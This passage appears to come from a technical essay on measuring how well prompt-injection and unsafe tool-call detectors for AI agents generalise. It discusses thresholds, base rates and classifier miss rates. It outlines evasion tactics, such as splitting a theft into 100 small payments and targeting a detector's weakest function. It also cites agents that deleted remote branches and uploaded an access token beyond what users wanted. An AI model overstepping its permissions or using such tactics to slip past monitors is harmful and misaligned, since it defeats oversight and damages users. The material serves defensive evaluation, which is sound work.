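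Resetting the threshold on the test pool can therefore show which of the two problems a detector has, but the resulting score is no longer a fair test score. It shows how the detector could perform if the company already had labelled calls to its new functions, and the threshold will also fit chance features of that pool. A tester should report this score separately from the score at the original threshold.

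A company can partly solve the problem after it adds a function, because the false-positive rate depends only on safe calls. It could collect 200 calls to `settle_invoice` that someone has confirmed as safe and set a threshold that flags two of them. It still wouldn't know what share of unsafe calls that threshold catches.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, did not use their test data for any such choice. They trained detectors on 694 prompts, set the thresholds on another 149 and then left them unchanged. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned as a detector, averaged over three random splits of the familiar data.

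| Test set | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% | Accuracy at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 0.982 | 55% | 96% | 96% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.868 | 44% | 58% | 75% |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes | 0.834 | 11% | 35% | 67% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 0.840 | 10% | 31% | 68% |

The second and fourth test sets differ by less than three points in AUROC, but recall at 1% false positives is more than four times as high on the second. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no company would use, so it can conceal poor performance at the strict ones. (The 55% for familiar sources is less reliable than the figures below it, because that test set has only 40 harmless prompts.)

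Akinrele and Gowda suggest that much of the loss comes from poor calibration, though they acknowledge they did not study calibration directly. Poor calibration can't explain the two recall columns, because the team read those figures from each test set's own curve of recall against false positives, which is equivalent to choosing the threshold afterwards. RoBERTa must have ranked some harmless prompts above most of the attacks.

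Accuracy at a fixed threshold is a better guide than AUROC to whether the threshold carried over. On the standard injection benchmark, RoBERTa ranked prompts better than a simple classifier that used text embeddings (AUROC of 0.840 against 0.803), but it labelled fewer of them correctly (68% against 72%) because its fixed threshold was less suitable.

These experiments used prompts, so their figures don't apply directly to tool calls. Tool calls could make some of the same problems worse, because their format is unusual for a detector trained on prose. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the false-positive rate of one fine-tuned prompt-injection detector reached 72% when harmless prompts were wrapped in JSON, the format that most tool calls use. When the prompts shifted to programming text, a different detector missed most attacks but raised few false alarms. A single F1 score wouldn't show a company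 which of these errors to expect.

### When harmful calls are rare

Test pools often contain about as many unsafe calls as safe ones, but in ordinary use nearly all calls are safe. Suppose one call in 1,000 is unsafe and a detector catches 95% of these. Out of 100,000 calls, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unsafe ones.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Balanced accuracy |
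|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% | 95% |
| 25% | 24,975 | 0.4% | 85% |

The ten-point drop in balanced accuracy means that a reviewer must go through about 264 alarms to find one harmful call, instead of 54, although the drop may look acceptable in a table of results. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.1%. By the rule of three, a tester would need at least 3,000 independent safe calls with no false alarms to show that a detector meets that standard.

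False alarms also interrupt the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If false alarms came at random, an agent would reach 20 after an average of 400 calls at a 5% false alarm rate, or 80 calls at 25%. False alarms caused by a new function are unlikely to be random, and an agent that keeps trying to use that function could get three blocks in a row almost at once.

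BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports error rates for this classifier, which it attributes to Anthropic. The classifier mistakenly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real internal requests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic dangerous actions and 17% of 52 real ones, in which the agent had done more than its user wanted. In Anthropic's internal log of such behaviour, one agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster.

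The classifier missed three times as large a share of real cases as of synthetic ones. Because there were only 52 real cases, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but even the low end is above the synthetic rate. Any pool of artificial attacks may therefore understate how often a classifier misses dangerous requests in real use. The comparison is weak evidence about new functions, because Anthropic did not separate the cases by whether the classifier had been trained on the functions involved. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, about one alarm in six would be correct at these rates.

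### Distance from the training data

A company could try to predict how well a detector will work on the company's functions by measuring how closely they resemble the training functions. The best evidence that this might work comes from software that looks for security flaws in code. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained a model called CodeBERT to distinguish flawed C and C++ code from the repaired versions. They measured each test item's distance from the most similar training item and sorted the test items into ten equal groups by that distance.

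In the nearest group, the model was right 83.4% of the time and wrongly flagged 16.7% of the repaired code. In the farthest, it was right 47.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and wrongly flagged 63.1%. As inputs became less familiar to a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder, its accuracy fell from 68% to 54%, but its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

Distance from the training data was much less useful for predicting individual mistakes. When Ievtushenko and colleagues used it to rank CodeBERT's answers by how likely they were to be wrong, the AUROC was 0.593. Ranking the types of change by distance also didn't match their order by accuracy. Code with flaws disclosed in 2024, later than the training examples, was farthest from the training data, but accuracy was higher on it (57.4%) than on code from unfamiliar projects (51.7%), which was closer. The team found repaired code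 from those projects tended to resemble flawed code in the training set.

The analogy with tool calls is limited. Each flawed piece of code in the study has a repaired version that may differ by only a few characters, and the data include no ordinary harmless code. Most safe tool calls are probably easier to recognise than these repaired versions. A tool-call detector can also find evidence in the user's request or the history, where a planted instruction may look the same whichever function is called. The team also chose its distance measure by how well it separated familiar from unfamiliar items in the same test data, so the relationship may look stronger than it would on fresh data.

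The results still suggest that distance can help a company decide which functions to test first. But they don't support a forecast such as "85% accuracy at a distance of 0.14", because with 20 held-out functions divided into four ranges of distance, the forecast for each range would be based on only five functions.

Scoring twins as pairs would also be useful in tool-call tests. Ievtushenko and colleagues counted how often CodeBERT classified both members of a pair correctly. It did so for 39.5% of pairs on familiar kinds of data and 18.9% on unfamiliar projects. Random guessing would give 25%. A model can score below 25% by often giving both twins the same label, which means it has missed the repair. A tester could pair an honest call to each held-out function with a fraudulent one that differs only in the account number. A detector that judged calls by function name would get no pairs right,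 even though its accuracy on individual calls would be 50%.

### What one pool cannot cover

A fixed pool contains attacks written before the detector was in use, but real attackers can change their methods when a detector stops them. Akinrele and Gowda cite work arguing that many prompt-injection detectors fail against attackers who adapt. Attackers can also choose which function to abuse. If a detector catches 98% of unsafe calls to 19 functions and 40% of those to the twentieth, its average recall across functions is about 95%. An attacker who finds the weak function and has a use for it faces a recall of 40%. The lowest recall for any function can matter more than the average, but measuring it requires many unsafe calls to each function.

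Some harm is spread over several calls. A thief who wants 12,000 euros could have the agent make 100 payments of 120 euros, each the size of an ordinary electricity bill. If the calls in a pool are labelled one at a time, each of these payments may be labelled safe. King and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling whole sessions, but successful attacks of this kind are hard to collect. Two of their 17 types of attack were chains of several tools, and the agent refused to complete either chain in any session, so the team had no successful examples to test the detectors on. They also left out harm that builds up over several sessions.

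A pool of test functions also can't show what was in a model's pretraining data. Even MOOD's specially trained classifiers started from models such as Gemma, whose pretraining data the team didn't control. Newly written functions avoid this problem only until the tester publishes them. Later models may then be trained on them, and a detector built on such a model could score higher on the same pool without being better at judging new functions.
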